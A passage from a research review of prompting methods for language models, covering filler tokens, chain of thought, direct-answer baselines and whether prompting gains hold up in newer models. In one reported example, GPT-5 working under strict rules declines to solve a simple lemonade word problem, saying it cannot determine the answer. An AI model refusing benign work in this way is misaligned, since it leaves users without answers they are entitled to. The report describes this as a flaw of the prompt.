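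Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, reproduced the main result with a new set of arithmetic problems. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score on these problems from 45.8% to 57.0%, and its score on multiplying four-digit numbers from 71.8% to 81.8%. The larger gain they report for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%, is unreliable. They couldn't prefill this model's replies, and it wrote out reasoning in roughly 90% of them. Discarding those replies left mostly the easier problems. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the arithmetic without filler, which left almost no room for a gain.

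All these gains are small compared with the gain from written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it had up to 12,000 tokens to reason in, about 45 points more than when it had to answer at once. Giving it five copies of the problem raised its score without reasoning by 6 points, or about 13% of that gap.

### A threshold, and how much lies beyond it

Gains are hard to compare across models because the ranking can depend on how they are measured. Five copies of the problem raised the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 20.9% to 26.1% on the competition problems. That gain is smaller than Opus 4.5's in percentage points (5.2 against 6.0) but larger relative to the starting score (25% against 13%). Greenblatt therefore converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to solve problems that the model gets right half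 the time.

With five copies of each problem, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a person three to four minutes. Greenblatt estimates that, once a model is capable enough to use repeats, they lengthen its time horizon by about 0.4 doublings, a factor of 2^0.4 ≈ 1.3. A horizon of three and a half minutes with repeats would therefore be a little over two and a half minutes without them. METR (2026), which tests AI models, found that the time horizon on its own tasks, mostly in software, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, 0.4 doublings would take nearly three months, although time horizons for maths without reasoning may grow at a different rate.

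The estimate is rough because nobody timed people on these problems. Instead, Opus 4.5 guessed how long each would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective American high-school contest. Greenblatt also left out GPT-3.5 and two small Claude models because too few of the problems were short enough to measure their horizons.

The threshold is harder to determine than the size of the gain. Greenblatt notes that it doesn't match a fixed level of accuracy. Sonnet 3.5 gained five points from a baseline of 20.9%, while DeepSeek-V3 gained less than two from 28.2%. A model's threshold also seems to vary by task. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 short chains of equations, such as one that states that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. Filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%, a far larger gain than Opus 4.5 made on Greenblatt's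 problems.

Even very small models sometimes improve. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted spaces, dots, dashes and similar tokens before the word "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, and the smallest gained the most, up to 12.4 points. However, this was the best result from many combinations of token and length. The prompts also contained no solved examples, so the filler may have helped the model with the answer format as much as with the question.

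### Is it extra computation or just a different prompt?

The filler itself, rather than the wording of the prompt, raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's post had suggested that mentioning "extra space to process the problem" might work as encouragement, and Greenblatt tested this. The model scored 45.2% with the plain prompt and 51.1% when the prompt included counting as filler and the usual explanation. It scored 50.4% with the filler but no explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens". When the prompt mentioned filler but didn't include any, the score was 45.8%. The type of filler hardly mattered for this model, since dots and 300 words of dummy Latin did about as well as counting.

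Filler helps more after the question than before it, as one would expect if the model uses the filler to compute. Causal attention keeps the model from working on a question at positions that come before it. Baherwani and colleagues repeated the word "pause" many times before or after the multiplication problems. Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% without the pauses, 73.4% with them before the problem, and 80.7% with them after it.

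When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, Brauer and colleagues could read the first number from the network's internal state at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. To test whether the model uses this content, they took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They copied the stored results at the dots from the first question into the model's processing of the second. The first question's answer typically rose from about the 96th most likely to the 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. They had changed only the stored results at the dots, so the model must have been using them.

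This doesn't explain every gain. Counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% when the prompt contained no solved examples. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from drawing on anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%, so the model wasn't using those positions to work on the problem. The filler may have shifted the model's attention or moved the answer to a different position. Filler can also disrupt a model's behaviour. With solved examples in the prompt, lists of animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model stopped giving short answers.

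There is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek V3 does real extra computation on simple tasks, and the controls suggest the same for Opus 4.5. This evidence doesn't carry over to every model that scores higher with filler, and not every model does score higher, as Leviathan and colleagues' control with full stops showed.

### Arithmetic and beyond

Greenblatt's maths results don't show whether filler and repeats help with anything beyond arithmetic. Many of the competition problems need little more than basic algebra and a calculation, and a model may fail at the calculation even when a person would find the algebra harder.

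Filler probably helps with more than arithmetic. In the follow-up, models answered questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. On questions with two links, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. With three links, Gemini rose from 18% to 34%, but Opus 4 only from 5% to 7%. Some of these questions include a small sum, but Brauer and colleagues also found gains on a task with no arithmetic. DeepSeek V3 improved from 61% to 70% when asked for things like the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. No one has yet tested whether filler helps with the harder parts of a competition problem.

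Chained questions also show how parallel work can help with a sequential task. In Greenblatt's example of an arithmetic expression, five of the six operations must be done in sequence, but a network with dozens of layers may have room for five steps. Extra positions could make each step more reliable without making the chain longer. On four-link questions, every model scored at or near chance. The number of links can't be the whole difficulty, because Opus 4.5 answered more than 75% of four-link questions correctly when the prompt listed all the relevant facts and repeated them along with the question.

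### An ability that went unnoticed

It isn't clear how models came to use filler. Jang and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its training and found that the ability grew gradually. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train it into Qwen3-235B with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, but neither produced a benefit from filler that remained when they tested the model afterwards.

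Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, is the oldest model in which Greenblatt found a measurable gain. Its score on the competition problems rose from 19.2% to 21.9% when the prompt contained five copies of the problem. That alone is weak evidence, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time and Greenblatt tested about twenty models. But Sonnet 3.5, released three months later, gained 5.2 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be chance.

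Pfau and colleagues published in April 2024, a month after Opus 3 came out, and the failures they cited came from the previous generation of models. By December 2025, when Greenblatt's results appeared, Anthropic no longer offered Opus 3 or Sonnet 3.5 to the public, so Greenblatt asked another researcher, Fabien Roger, to run the tests on them.

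## How much does asking for step-by-step reasoning add?

On problems that take several steps, asking a model to write out its reasoning often raises accuracy by tens of percentage points, far more than repeats or filler do. On most other questions it adds little. The measured gain also depends on the comparison, because many models write out their reasoning even when asked for only the answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured one model's gain on competition maths in two ways and got 2.7 points and 16.0 points.

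### How a written step helps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a word problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. In the example, a model that answers immediately gives 27. When it writes out its reasoning, it calculates 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

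Writing out the steps reduces the work in each pass through the network. To continue "23 − 20 =", the model has to do one subtraction. The "3" it writes becomes part of its input, so continuing "3 + 6 =" takes one addition. A model that answers at once has to pick out the numbers, subtract and add before it produces its first token. A large network has enough layers for two operations, so it could in principle get this problem right in one pass, but each written step makes the next token easier to predict.

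Written reasoning, unlike filler text, can lift the hard limit that the number of layers sets on longer problems. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a model with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can carry out any computation made of T simple logical operations, even if each operation needs the result of the one before. Like the proofs about filler, this concerns what some setting of the weights could do, so they also trained models on tasks that probably can't be done in parallel, such as squaring a number, then squaring the result, and so on. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but a great many when they didn't, and some failed altogether.

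The reasoning has to be long enough for the problem. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), step-by-step reasoning adds little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but it lets a model solve more sequential problems if the number grows in proportion to the length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means roughly 10 steps in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

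Wei and colleagues ran three controls to check that the improvement comes from the written steps. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. In another, it gave the answer before the reasoning. Both scored about the same as answering directly, so neither the extra tokens nor the mere presence of an explanation produced the gain. In the third control, the model wrote only an equation. This helped with problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is difficult.

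### From worked examples to one sentence

Wei and colleagues got models to reason by putting eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its working. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The method helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions that reached the right answer and found the reasoning sound in 48.

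Worked examples are labelled data, so prompting with them isn't cheap prompting in this report's sense. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", which they placed at the start of the model's reply. After the model had continued from there, they added a second cue, such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get a final answer they could score. Starting the reply this way is now called prefilling, although most people now put the sentence in the request.

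That sentence raised the GSM8K score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples brought it to 48.7%, so the sentence alone accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement. On MultiArith, a set of simpler multi-step problems, the score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Kojima and colleagues also list a GSM8K score of 33% for a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task. The prompted model scored higher, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting, because text-davinci-002 had itself been further trained to follow instructions.

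Later variants tell the model how to organise its reasoning. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) first examined the mistakes GPT-3 made on 100 GSM8K problems when prompted with "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 misunderstood 27 of the problems, left out a step in 12 and miscalculated in 7. The paper's own prompt tells the model to devise a plan and then carry it out, and a longer version also tells it to extract the relevant numbers and calculate carefully. Across six sets of arithmetic problems, average accuracy was 70.4% with "Let's think step by step", 72.9% with the planning prompt and 76.7% with the longer version. The scores on GSM8K were much closer, at 56.4%, 58.2% and 59.3%. One reason may be that the new prompts target missing steps and calculation errors, while most of the mistakes on GSM8K were misunderstandings.

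Another family of prompts breaks the question into smaller ones. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, describes self-ask, in which the model first decides whether it needs to ask follow-up questions. If so, it writes and answers them before answering the original question. For example, to find out where a film's director was born, it would first ask who directed the film. In least-to-most prompting, the model lists all the sub-problems first, then solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. Least-to-most prompting didn't improve on ordinary chain of thought on GSM8K. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that most GSM8K test questions needed no more steps than the worked examples had shown.

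On GSM8K, getting the model to write out its reasoning produces a large gain, and further instructions about the form of that reasoning add much less.

### Which tasks gain

Kojima and colleagues saw little or no benefit on single-step arithmetic problems, and the step-by-step sentence lowered accuracy on the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 64.6%. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, chain of thought averaged 56.8% and direct answers 56.1%.

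Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave the same result. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on the harder problems of MATH, but was close to zero on most questions about common sense, language and reading. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. This marker is crude but easy to apply. If neither the question nor a trial answer contains a calculation, written reasoning probably won't help much.

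Sprague and colleagues then split problem solving into planning and execution. The model first wrote a plan as a short computer program, then either gave the answer directly, worked through the program step by step, or had a Python interpreter run it. Planning followed by a direct answer gave only part of the usual gain. Most of the gain came when the model also worked through the steps in writing, and using the interpreter usually did better still. So chain of thought mainly helps a model calculate and keep track of results, as we would expect if the benefit comes from feeding each result back into the network.

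This also suggests why step-by-step reasoning doesn't help with some questions that have several parts. For example, Sprague and colleagues found no overall improvement on MuSiQue. The model can look up each fact it needs in the passages it was given, and there is little to compute with those facts.

### What counts as a direct answer?

Every gain in this section is the score with step-by-step reasoning minus the score for direct answers, and the direct score depends on how the researchers obtained those answers. Kojima and colleagues' results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, are an early example. With one cue for the final answer, the model scored 12.7% directly and 54.8% with reasoning, a gain of 42 points. With the plainer cue "The answer is", it scored 54.3% directly and 52.3% with reasoning, a loss of 2 points. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the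 12.7% probably reflects replies that the scoring rule couldn't parse as yes or no.

Newer models pose a different problem, because they often write out reasoning when nobody has asked for it. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that have a switchable reasoning mode. With the mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to maths questions without answer options.

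On these open-ended questions, telling the models to answer directly without any reasoning only reduced the share of replies with visible reasoning from 99.7% to 62.0% across the models, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. On yes-or-no questions, the same instruction almost eliminated reasoning, and accuracy hardly changed. The form of the question can affect whether a model reasons visibly even when the mathematics stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote one set of maths questions in three forms and gave them to Qwen3-32B without telling it to avoid reasoning. The model gave a bare answer 62.5% of the time when it had to confirm or reject a proposed solution, 10.5% when it chose from a list, and never when it had to produce the number itself.

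Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. A score for "answering without reasoning" may therefore reflect a good deal of reasoning, especially on the tasks where reasoning helps most.

### Two baselines for the same gain

To measure how much this matters, Ariel and colleagues ran every model in three conditions:

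- With chain of thought, the prompt includes "Let's think step by step."
- In the requested baseline, the prompt asks for the final answer alone, without any working.
- In the forced baseline, the prompt is the same, but the researchers also write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stop it after at most 16 more tokens.

One of the questions asks what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, one of the Qwen3 models still wrote 84 tokens, including the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. When given the start of its answer, the same model wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong because the question asks only for the multiplier, 3/2. With chain of thought, it wrote 218 tokens and answered correctly.

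In the main experiment, Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. They used questions from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. They ran a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, as a final check after completing the other analyses. Because small changes in wording can shift accuracy, they averaged each result over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

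A requested answer counted as long if it ran past 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. The share of long answers, w, averaged 43% on both maths benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. The strictest request was "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances." The models still gave long answers to it a third of the time.

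Length alone doesn't prove that a model reasoned, so Ariel and colleagues had another language model check 2,525 of the requested answers for at least one step that the question didn't already contain. It found such a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in no more than 1% of the short ones. Two human raters agreed with the checking model about as often as with each other.

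On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, the requested answers were also much more accurate than the forced ones: 38.0% were right, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers. On those questions, the requested baseline therefore already included about 70% of chain-of-thought's gain over forced answers. Where the requested answers were short, 24.3% were right, not far below the 27.9% for forced answers.

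Rewording the request gives the best evidence that written reasoning causes the difference. Ariel and colleagues asked for the final answer in four different ways and changed nothing else in the prompt. For all 13 models whose share of long GSM8K answers changed noticeably with the wording, accuracy in the requested baseline rose with that share. The wording made almost no difference to accuracy in the forced baseline, where the models had no room to reason.

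### One strong model, two gains

Qwen4-Max, a commercial Alibaba model run with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate model in the study. On the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, its accuracy with chain of thought was 2.7 points higher than that of its requested answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points higher than that of its forced answers (95% interval 12.5 to 19.5).

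When asked for only the answer, the model still gave long answers to 79% of the problems. The judge also read 80 of this model's long answers, sampled from the two maths benchmarks, and found reasoning in every one. So the 2.7 points mostly measure the effect of asking for reasoning from a model that was already reasoning without being asked.

A simple correction connects the two gains. Write C for accuracy with chain of thought, F for the forced baseline and R for the requested baseline. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

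R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, w is 0.79, so the formula predicts a gain of 16.0 × 0.21 ≈ 3.4 points over the requested baseline. The measured gain was 2.7 points, and its interval includes 3.4.

The assumptions hold only roughly, though the resulting errors partly cancel. Long requested answers on MATH-500 were less accurate than chain of thought, which makes the formula predict too small a gain. But models answered at length more often on harder questions, where reasoning is likely to help most, and this makes the predicted gain too large.

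The correction failed on HotpotQA. Many answers there are long names, so a reply can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning. The judge found a reasoning step in only 20% of the long answers. Raising the threshold to 64 tokens doesn't help, because most answers with reasoning are shorter than that. There was also little to correct, since the median model gained only 0.7 points from chain of thought. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction worked only when the scoring accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

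### Why strong models can seem to gain little

Models differ in how often they reason unasked, so the choice of baseline shrinks some models' gains more than others' and changes which models seem to benefit more. Ariel and colleagues checked which model in each possible pair gained more from chain of thought. Switching the baseline reversed the answer for 20% of pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500, 18% on BIG-Bench Hard and 21% on HotpotQA. On the first three benchmarks, changing the template but keeping the same baseline reversed it for only 4% to 8% of pairs.

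They also tested six larger models, and the results show how such a reversal happens. The table gives GSM8K results for three of these models, counting correct answers in any format. The last column gives the corrected gain over the forced baseline.

| Model | Long answers (w) | Forced | Requested | Chain of thought | Gain over forced | Gain over requested | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
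| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 34.5 | 56.4 | 95.1 | 60.6 | 38.8 | 35.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.3% | 56.2 | 56.5 | 96.8 | 40.6 | 40.4 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10% | 69.2 | 71.2 | 97.0 | 27.8 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

The Llama and Mistral models score the same in the requested baseline, and Mistral gains slightly more over that baseline from chain of thought. But Llama reached its score by writing out its working on two questions in five. In the forced baseline, Mistral solves far more of these problems than Llama in a single pass, and Llama's gain from chain of thought is 20 points larger than Mistral's.

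The choice of baseline matters most for the claim that strong models gain little. Ariel and colleagues estimated how a model's gain from chain of thought varies with its baseline accuracy. On MATH-500, a model that was 10 points more accurate in the forced baseline gained about 10.7 points more, compared with only about 0.3 points more for the same difference in the requested baseline. On GSM8K, more accurate models gained more over the forced baseline but less over the requested one. Neither GSM8K trend is clearly different from zero, but the two trends are clearly different from each other.

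A strong model can therefore show a small gain over the requested baseline for two reasons, which that comparison can't distinguish. The model may already reason in its "direct" answers, as Qwen4-Max did on MATH-500. Or it may be able to solve most of the problems in one pass, in which case the gain will be small even over forced answers. On a sample of 100 GSM8K questions, Qwen4-Max got 90.2% right in the forced baseline, which left less than 10 points to gain.

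The baseline also affects comparisons with older work. Wei and colleagues compared chain of thought with prompts whose examples showed only answers, and Kojima and colleagues compared it with a cue that led straight to the answer. Both baselines left the model less room to reason than a polite request does. Later studies, covered in the next section, report smaller gains in newer models, and part of that decline may come from a different baseline.

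### Five solved examples that help or hurt

Whether examples in the prompt help or hurt can even depend on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions in the prompt, each followed by its answer without any working, and then asked the real question. These examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points within the requested baseline but raised it by 2.87 points within the forced baseline.

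Both results are correct. The examples show the model that an answer is just a number, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the requested baseline, models that had been reasoning without being asked stopped and lost accuracy. In the forced baseline, they already had no room to reason, so only the benefit of the examples remained. A researcher who used only one baseline would have concluded either that solved examples help with arithmetic or that they harm it.

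### Which baseline to use

The right baseline depends on how the model will be used. A company that will ask its model for short answers and accept whatever comes back should measure gains against the requested baseline, since that is what its users would otherwise get. Ariel and colleagues calculated how much a team could lose by choosing the wrong baseline if it can run chain of thought on only a third of its models. When the team picked those models by their gains over forced answers but ran the others with a plain request, it lost 13.1 points per chosen model on MATH-500, compared with picking by the requested baseline. Multiplying each gain by 1 − w removed most of that loss, and counting long replies on 50 questions was enough to estimate w.

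The forced baseline comes closer to what a model can do without written reasoning. Greenblatt's experiments with repeats and filler used a version of it, which is one reason letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason seemed to add so much there. But beginning a reply and cutting it short can change a model's behaviour in other ways. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the answer was begun for it. Reasoning can't explain that difference, because the model rarely wrote long answers to these problems. Lei and colleagues saw some models react badly to a similar opening, either putting their reasoning in the space meant for the answer or giving one answer and then revising it.

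Testers may soon be unable to choose whether a model reasons before answering. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. A tester can still ask such a model for only the answer. A tester can also try to write the start of the model's answer, but some developers don't allow this, as Baherwani and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6.

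If only the requested baseline is left, testing "Let's think step by step" compares two replies that both follow reasoning. A gain near zero then means that the sentence isn't worth adding, but the model could still be much less accurate without its reasoning. The length of the visible reply doesn't show whether the model reasoned, because a one-word answer may follow thousands of tokens of reasoning in a separate channel. Ariel and colleagues could rule out such hidden reasoning for Qwen4-Max because the provider's bill listed no reasoning tokens.

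## Do prompting gains survive in newer models?

Asking a model to reason raises scores much less in recent models than it did in 2022, mainly because developers now train models to reason without being asked. Reasoning itself still raises scores, in some models by more than ten points. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare "Let's think step by step" to the hand-designed features of early machine learning, which training eventually made unnecessary. They expect models to do better in time when given the question without that phrase. The evidence so far shows only that the phrase adds little once a model reasons by default. Solved examples still help some models and hurt others, and expert personas may never have helped much.

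### Why a gain can disappear

Suppose a prompt raises an older model's benchmark score from 50% to 70% but doesn't raise its successor's. If the successor scores 70% with or without the prompt, training has probably provided the improvement that once required the prompt. If it scores 98% both ways, the benchmark is too easy to show much further gain, and the prompt might still help with harder questions. If it scores 70% without the prompt but 65% with it, the prompt now makes its answers worse.

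Readers need both scores, not just the difference between them, to tell these cases apart. They also need to know how the researchers measured the plain score. None of the main studies below used a forced baseline, so their models could often reason in the "plain" condition too.

### Hard science questions

The best-known evidence of a decline comes from *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), a paper by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% of them right. Each model answered every question 25 times with "Think step by step" and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking.

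Among the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy most in Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (11.7), and least in GPT-4o-mini (4.4, not statistically significant). Among the three reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. With the prompt, the reasoning models also took 20–80% longer to reply, an extra 10 to 20 seconds or so, which is a long delay for a gain of about three points.

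These results show a difference between two kinds of model that were both on sale in 2025, not a decline over time. Their baselines also differ. An ordinary model that follows the instruction to answer directly does little or no reasoning, so its gain reflects the value of reasoning. A reasoning model can still reason before it answers, so its gain reflects only the value of asking it to reason.

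Meincke and colleagues also tried a third prompt, which gave the question with no instruction about how to answer. Most models then wrote brief reasoning on their own. This is the relevant comparison for people who type questions into a chatbot. They already get part of the benefit of step-by-step prompting, though an instruction to be brief can remove it.

The step-by-step prompt also made some models less consistent. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model got right in all 25 attempts. On this measure Sonnet 3.5 improved by 10.1 points, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2, even though reasoning generally raised average accuracy. Average accuracy can rise while this count falls because one mistake in 25 attempts is enough to exclude a question. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and its attempts are independent, the chance that all 25 are correct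 is p²⁵, which is only 60% at p = 0.98. A prompt that lifts a hard question from 20% to 80% and lowers an easy one from 100% to 98% therefore raises average accuracy but reduces the expected number of questions answered correctly all 25 times.

An earlier report by the same team, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), shows how much such scoring rules matter. The team asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA question 100 times and applied three rules, counting a question as solved if the model was right in all 100 attempts, at least 90, or at least 51. They then removed the line that told the model how to format its answer. Under the strictest rule, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 12.1 points and GPT-4o's by 8.6. Under the majority rule, GPT-4o-mini gained 1.5 points and GPT-4o lost 1.5, and neither change was significant. The formatting line therefore helps people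 who can't tolerate an occasional error, but makes little difference if they ask repeatedly and take the most common answer.

Under the 100% rule, neither model did significantly better than 25%, which Meincke and colleagues used as the score for guessing. That baseline is too high, because a model that guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row. A guesser would score 25% by picking one answer to each question and repeating it.

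### Prompts for models that already reason

Preet and colleagues, the IBM researchers who found no gain from repeating the prompt, provide the strongest evidence that training has absorbed a prompt's benefit. They also tested five prompts that ask for reasoning. One simply tells the model to think step by step, another adds that it should think as a reliability engineer, and the most elaborate has it make up and solve three similar problems first.

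On the eight models that ran without a reasoning mode, all five prompts raised scores, by 3.92 to 4.69 points. The differences among the prompts were not significant, so a one-sentence prompt did about as well as one with three invented problems. On the four open models that reason by default, all five prompts scored slightly below the direct prompt, by at most 0.51 points. Saturation can't explain this, because no model in the study reached 70% on four of the ten datasets.

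Switching on reasoning still raised scores in tests by Preet and colleagues, from 61.20% to 73.94% for GPT-5.4 (12.74 points) and from 68.11% to 70.22% for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 2.1 points). They checked the logs to make sure that neither model had produced reasoning tokens with the mode off, because the original GPT-5 had kept reasoning on 18.2% of the questions even when they asked for none. But the logs count only tokens in the separate reasoning channel. With the mode off, the models could still have written some working in their visible replies, which would make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it is.

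The four points gained from a prompt and the 12.74 gained from switching reasoning on aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models. Preet and colleagues tried the prompts on Llama, Mistral, Granite, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight models, and the switch on GPT-5.4 and Claude. Nobody gave GPT-5.4 a step-by-step prompt with its reasoning off, which would show how much of the 12.74 points the prompt alone can recover. Allowing more reasoning by raising the token limit eightfold added only 0.48 to 2.10 points, probably because the models used no more than a fifth of the larger allowance.

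One prompt, which had the model write a background document and then answer from it, lowered the reasoning models' scores by 2.95 points. A likely reason is that the document can contain errors, which the model then relies on.

A scoring mistake could have lowered the results far more than any prompt in the study did. The prompt that asks for three invented problems makes the model write four answers in the same format, three to its own problems and then one to the real question. Scoring the last answer gives an average of 52.96%, the highest of all the prompts, while scoring the first would have given 22.50%, by far the lowest.

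### Grade-school maths

Pushkin and colleagues compared three models of similar size on GSM8K. Mistral tuned Mathstral for multi-step mathematics. Qwen2.5 is a general model with some extra strength in reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without that specialisation. The last column of the table gives the best score when the prompt included one to sixteen solved GSM8K problems.

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Best with dataset examples |
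|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The step-by-step sentence added 14.1 points for Llama but 2.3 for each of the others. On one problem, Llama began its reply with a wrong answer, worked out the right one a few lines later, and then returned to the wrong one. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order and got it right. Pushkin and colleagues put the sentence at the start of the model's reply, which makes it harder for Llama to open with an answer. The specialised model seldom needs this help, as we would expect if training had taught it to reason before answering.

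Solved examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. The drop came from the style of the examples, since the score stayed at 83.6% when the prompt contained sixteen solutions that Mathstral had written itself. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating someone else's way of writing solutions distracts the model from the problem. Prompting could also hurt older models, since having ChatGPT re-read the question lowered some of its scores in 2023.

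Some of the apparent harm from adding examples to the prompt comes from the scoring method. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched its reply for the dataset's answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final answer separately. Mathstral's score dropped under both methods.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, makes the stronger claim that a prompt that helps an older model can harm a newer one, and calls this the "Prompting Inversion". Khan wrote a prompt that tells the model to act as a mathematical reasoning engine and forbids it to use common sense or outside knowledge. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o solved 88 with the question alone, 93 with a step-by-step instruction and 97 with Khan's prompt. GPT-5 solved 97, 99 and 97 under the same three conditions.

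Khan then ran GPT-5 on 1,317 problems. It scored 94.00% with the question alone, 96.36% with the step-by-step instruction and 94.00% with the rules. The rules no longer improved on the question alone, and they cancelled the benefit of the step-by-step request they contained.

Khan argues that the rules keep a weaker model from making unwarranted assumptions but make a stronger one too literal. In one example, Sarah sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the rules, GPT-5 replied that the phrase might mean the same total price and that it couldn't determine the answer. The evidence for Khan's explanation is thin, though this example is persuasive. GPT-4o's advantage with the rules rests on four problems from a single run, and in one case that Khan presents as an error under the step-by-step prompt, the model reaches the right answer.

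GSM8K is also nearly saturated for GPT-5. A model that scores 94% can gain at most six points from any prompt, so a small gain is weak evidence about how much the prompt would help on harder problems.

The choice of baseline accounts for another part of the decline since 2022. Kojima and colleagues compared the step-by-step sentence with a cue that led straight to the answer. Khan and Pushkin and colleagues gave their models the bare question. When Ariel and colleagues similarly left out any instruction about working, practically every reply ran past 16 tokens. Chain of thought still adds a great deal over forced direct answers in some models from 2026, such as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. But Qwen4-Max gained only 6.1 points on GSM8K over forced direct answers, and 1.4 over requested direct answers.

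### Code generation

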